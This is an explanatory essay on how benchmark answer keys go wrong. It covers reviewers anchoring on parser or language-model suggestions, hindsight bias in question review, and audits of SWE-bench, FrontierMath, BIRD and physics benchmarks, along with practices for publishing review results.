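Builders can combine blind answering with a review of the keyed answers. *HEART-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict decisions that fit a character, had four experts from outside the project audit 176 questions. Three answered with the key hidden, and all three chose the keyed answer on 157 (89.2%). Two of the three chose it on each of the other 19, and the fourth expert then approved those 19 keys without changes. The blind answers are good evidence for the key, but the fourth expert's approvals are weaker because that expert knew which answer was keyed.

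### Anchoring on a parser's output

In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) measured what happens when people correct a parser's output instead of labelling sentences from scratch. A parser is a program that works out how the words in a sentence depend on one another. Builders of grammar datasets often ran a parser first and had people fix its mistakes.

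Five students with months of training worked on 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. For each sentence, one student wrote the labels from scratch and another reviewed them. A third corrected the output of a parser called Turbo, and a fourth corrected the output of one called RBG. None of the three reviewers knew whether the labels came from a person or a program. This produced three answer keys for the same sentences. The table shows the percentage of words for which each parser matched each key.

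| Answer key | Turbo | RBG |
|---|---|---|
| A person's labels, reviewed by another person | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Turbo's output, corrected by a person | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| RBG's output, corrected by a person | 84.4 | 87.9 |

The two parsers scored equally well against the human key, but each beat the other by about four points when the key was its own corrected output. Each also scored two to three points higher against the other parser's corrected output than against the human key, so using any parser's corrected output as the key made parsers in general look better.

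The scores could have been higher because correction produces a better key. To check this, the fifth student ranked the competing labels wherever the keys differed, without knowing where they came from. These judges preferred the human key's label 57–64% of the time. Most of the loss in quality came where the two parsers had disagreed. When a reviewer had approved a label that only one parser proposed, the judges preferred the human alternative 74–85% of the time, compared with 52–58% when both parsers had proposed it.

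A builder could therefore run two unrelated oracle models and review their disagreements most carefully. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) supports this. Experts checked 100 claims that one model had accepted as correct. They found errors in 27.3% of the claims that a second model disputed and 2.2% of the others. There were only five errors in total, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

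Berzak and colleagues recount that an earlier study, done in 1993 for the Penn Treebank, a large collection of grammatically labelled English, had concluded that correcting a program's labels was faster than starting from scratch and gave better and more consistent results. But consistency is weak evidence of quality here, because people who start from the same suggestion tend to agree even when it is wrong.

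### Suggestions from language models

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) found a much larger effect on a more subjective task. Crowdworkers read 200 quotes from New York community discussions about COVID-19 and chose which of 20 themes applied. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some groups worked unaided, and others saw themes suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1.

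Without suggestions, the majority chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had picked. With suggestions, it chose 81–87%, even when the screen showed that the suggestions came from an AI. This raised the models' scores, although their answers had not changed. GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.47 against the unaided labels to 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, and Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way.

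GPT-4's suggestions did not save the annotators time, although those who saw them felt more confident. The suggestions also made the annotators look more reliable by increasing their agreement. The share of GPT-4's themes that all five annotators chose rose from 8% to 38% when the screen highlighted them in advance. If reviewers have all seen the same suggested label, high agreement between them is therefore little reason to trust that label.

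These annotators weren't experts, and many of the quotes had no single right answer, so an engineer reading a start time off a chart may be harder to sway. Some suggestions may also have improved the labels by reminding people of themes they had overlooked.

*WhoSaidIt* (2026) reports a gain from showing annotators a model's answers. The annotators marked what a text reveals about the speaker, such as gender or being vegetarian, and saw the model's answer only after giving their own. An expert then reviewed texts on which the people and the model disagreed. Among these texts, the labels people had applied were nearly always right, but for most labels they had missed about half the texts that should have had the label. The model had correctly labelled some of the texts they missed. The miss rate is probably lower in the dataset as a whole, because the expert concentrated on disagreements.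 Because the annotators answered first, there is also a record of their judgements without the model's help.

Another approach is to show reviewers two conflicting model answers, as *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) does for historical documents, so that they have no single answer to rely on. But if both models make the same mistake, their answers agree and nothing alerts reviewers to the error.

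### Which mistakes reviewers miss

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports, a task with clear right answers. Each screen showed a table and a figure supposedly from an AI, but the researchers had chosen the figures themselves so that they could plant particular mistakes. The figure was wrong on four of the seven screens that counted.

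Participants judged about two-thirds of the screens correctly, compared with the 57% that someone would have got by rejecting every figure. They caught 82% of the typing errors and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of the figures that broke the rules for what counts as a company's emissions, even though the rules were on every screen. On one table, 79% of participants rejected a correct figure. Recognising that it was correct required knowing about two ways of accounting for electricity.

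Reviewers of incident questions will probably show the same pattern. They can easily notice a start time that doesn't match the chart, but a correlation label based on a misread thread is much harder to catch because they have to understand how the systems are connected. The mistakes left after a review are therefore likely to be the ones that take the most expertise to find.

A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect, and neither did starting with three wrong figures in a row as a warning. Participants who liked AI more missed more errors. When participants had to type in the right figure after rejecting one, they rejected fewer figures, both right and wrong. A benchmark builder could remove this incentive to accept labels by having reviewers enter an answer every time, even when they agree with the label.

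The study had no group that worked without proposed figures, so it can't show how many of the missed errors were due to anchoring and how many to the difficulty of the task.

### From 75 wrong labels to 37

Suppose an oracle model mislabels 75 of 750 questions. Reviewers who see the model's labels fix 60% of these errors, or 45, and leave the other 30. They also wrongly change 1% of the 675 correct labels, which is about seven. The final answer key has about 37 wrong labels, or 4.9%, roughly the rate that Li and colleagues found in AutoBencher.

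The review has halved the error rate, but the builder can't tell this from the number of labels changed, which is about 52 (6.9%). If the oracle instead mislabelled 150 questions and the reviewers corrected only 30% of them, they would again correct 45. If they also wrongly changed six of the 600 good labels, the change rate would be almost the same, at 6.8%, but 111 labels (14.8%) would be wrong after the review.

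Reviewers can do a lot of harm by changing labels unnecessarily, because so many of the labels are already correct. In the original example, reviewers who wrongly changed 6.7% of the correct labels would introduce 45 errors, as many as they fixed.

A second reviewer would find less than 60% of the remaining mistakes if some are harder to notice than others. Suppose 45 of the 75 mistakes are easy to notice, with an 80% chance of being caught, and 30 are hard, with a 30% chance. The first reviewer catches 36 easy mistakes and nine hard ones. That leaves nine easy and 21 hard, and an equally good second reviewer would catch about 45% of those 30.

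Builders can plant mistakes, as Beck and colleagues did, to estimate how many real ones reviewers miss. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted mistakes and correct 45 real ones, the oracle probably made about 75, so about 30 remain. This estimate will be too low if the planted mistakes are easier to spot than the oracle's.

### Reviewers who know how the incident ended

Even if every label is true, reviewers may approve questions that nobody could answer. Suppose the checkout line in the invented incident has three similar small bumps, at 13:20, 13:50 and 14:10. A reviewer who has read that the faulty release went out at 14:10 will easily see the last bump as the start of the failure, but a candidate who hasn't read this can't tell it from the others.

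Psychologists call this hindsight bias. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes the usual experiment, in which people estimate how likely several outcomes are, learn which one happened, and then estimate again. They show hindsight bias if they now rate the actual outcome as more likely than before.

This evidence comes from other fields, so it is unclear how strongly the bias affects people who check benchmark questions. *Prior and Prejudice* (2020) cites hindsight bias as a reason to expect that knowing an outcome can distort a review, but it studied conference reviewers' bias against papers that had been submitted before.

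Changing the order of work is an easy precaution. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study of how people rate chatbot answers, the analysts made their own assessments before reading anyone else's to avoid hindsight bias. Reviewers of incident questions could likewise answer from the chart before opening the thread. EgoSchema's builders asked reviewers whether a question was answerable while the correct answer was marked on the screen, which is less reliable. Reviewers can't forget a thread after reading it, so people who have already checked the labels should not test whether the questions are answerable.

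### CloudIR-Bench: annotators from outside

The two annotators of CloudIR-Bench, released in October 2026, had not worked on the incidents they labelled. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they may have misunderstood some reports because they had no direct contact with the systems' owners. The annotators settled their differences by discussion.

Using a second annotator catches one person's mistakes, but two outsiders can misunderstand a report in the same way. The labels also depend on what the companies chose to disclose. The annotators' high agreement on the Microsoft and Google reports therefore suggests that those reports stated a cause clearly, but it isn't evidence that the stated cause was complete.

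A carefully labelled question can still be unanswerable. Candidates receive a description of the symptoms and must name the cause and the fix. In one case, customers could not attach files to support requests on two Google services. According to the incident report, the cause was a configuration change to a load balancer, which distributes traffic between servers. A model blamed the service, interface or database that handled the uploads. Tran and colleagues counted this as a failure, although nothing in the description pointed to the load balancer.

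They checked 375 predicted causes and 375 predicted fixes from three models and judged about 26% of each to be correct. They also write that finding the right fix requires system-specific reasoning about actions that the symptoms don't reveal. Giving the same summaries to experienced engineers from other companies would show how many of the failures were avoidable.

### Faults that experts had passed

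Many faults can survive expert review. According to OpenAI, three engineers independently checked each task in SWE-bench Verified before its release, but the later audit's findings mean that at least 16% of the whole benchmark was faulty. The audit also showed why a model's success doesn't prove that a task is answerable. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the model's reasoning included a detail that was in the software's release notes but not in the task description.

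FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. According to the website systems-analysis.ru, an early second review of 35 problems found two wrong answers and six problems with missing assumptions. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The research group corrected 135 problems and removed 12 the following month, together 42% of the benchmark, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026).

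Builders can also miss many errors when they recheck their own benchmark. *SALUS* (2026) reports a manual check of 200 randomly chosen tasks from BIRD, a benchmark for turning questions into database queries. The check found errors in 68 tasks (34%). BIRD's builders had left 47 of those 68 unchanged in their own manual update.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), an audit of physics benchmarks, shows how the choice of questions to audit affects the corrected scores. Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-written test, has 202 physics questions, and physicists examined the 98 that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt in an earlier run. They attributed the failures to the question or its reference answer in 86 cases, to the grader in four and to the model in eight. Removing the 86 faulty questions raised the model's score from 47.3% to 78.7%.

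Nearly all of that rise comes from having fewer questions. A score of 47.3% on 202 questions is about 96 correct answers, and 78.7% on the remaining 116 is about 91. The physicists did not check questions the model had passed, so faults that helped it may remain. They could also see the model's answers, which could have biased them in its favour.

The result for CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions on condensed matter theory, is more convincing because the physicists audited every question. They found faults in 30, repaired 29 of those and removed the other. GPT-5.6-Sol's score then rose from 61.0% to 87.2% on almost the same set of questions.

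OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit that tried to prevent anchoring. A model first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark. Five engineers reviewed each flagged task and formed their own opinions before reading the model's analysis. They judged 249 tasks to be broken (34.1% of the benchmark), compared with 200 (27.4%) in a parallel review led by AI agents. But the engineers saw the reference solution from the start, so hindsight could have made some vague tasks look clearer than they were. They also reviewed only flagged tasks, so the true number of broken tasks may be higher.

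These audits show that benchmark builders shouldn't assume a low error rate just because experts approved every question. The percentages aren't estimates of ARFBench's error rate, because the audits cover different kinds of faults and a question about when a line starts rising can be wrong in fewer ways than a research problem in physics.

Models can help experts decide which labels to check. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) found errors in about 42% of the items in each of two datasets for translating English into logic, and correcting them changed models' scores by up to 23 points. If a model chose the most suspicious items, a person could bring the labels to 90% accuracy by reviewing 20% of one dataset and 5% of the other. A tenth of the labels would still be wrong, so more review would be needed.

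### What a builder can publish

A benchmark builder can start by publishing how many labels reviewers changed and why. *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), a benchmark on Islamic scholarship, reports that experts re-examined 462 questions flagged after a trial run and corrected 112. It also lists the types of correction, including 78 revised reference answers.

The change rate should be accompanied by a blind check, because benchmarks with the same rate can have very different numbers of remaining errors. The builder could have new reviewers answer a random sample of questions, then publish how often their answers matched the key before any discussion. It should also state whether the reviewers had the thread. A sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* reports five errors in 100 claims and an estimated error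 rate of 3.2%, with a range of 0.7% to 6.7%. In a benchmark of 750 questions, that range would mean about five to 50 wrong labels.

Disputed questions are worth publishing too, with the arguments on each side, as *From Small to Large* (2026) does for a set of medical questions. Claude Opus 5.5 examined 612 of them, choosing its own answer before rating the answer key, and a second reviewer was told to defend the key. They still rejected or questioned 125 keys, and the researchers released these with both sets of reasons for clinicians to check. Removing all 125 questions raised every model's score by two to three points and barely changed the ranking. The auditor may make the same mistakes as the models under test, so a person needs to decide whether its objections are right.

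Finally, users need somewhere to report mistakes and a way to see what happened to their reports. Epoch AI publishes a dated list of changes to FrontierMath and keeps the old version available, so readers can tell which version a score refers to. It has also planned larger rewards for people who find errors. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an audit of that whole benchmark, in which 15–24% of the tasks were judged unsolvable. The benchmark's maintainers, by contrast, did not reply to a report of the problem.

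Labels for confidential incidents are harder to correct, because outsiders can point out that a label contradicts the chart but can't check it against the thread. Someone inside the company has to check it, ideally against the system's logs as well, and publish the decision even when the evidence has to stay private.
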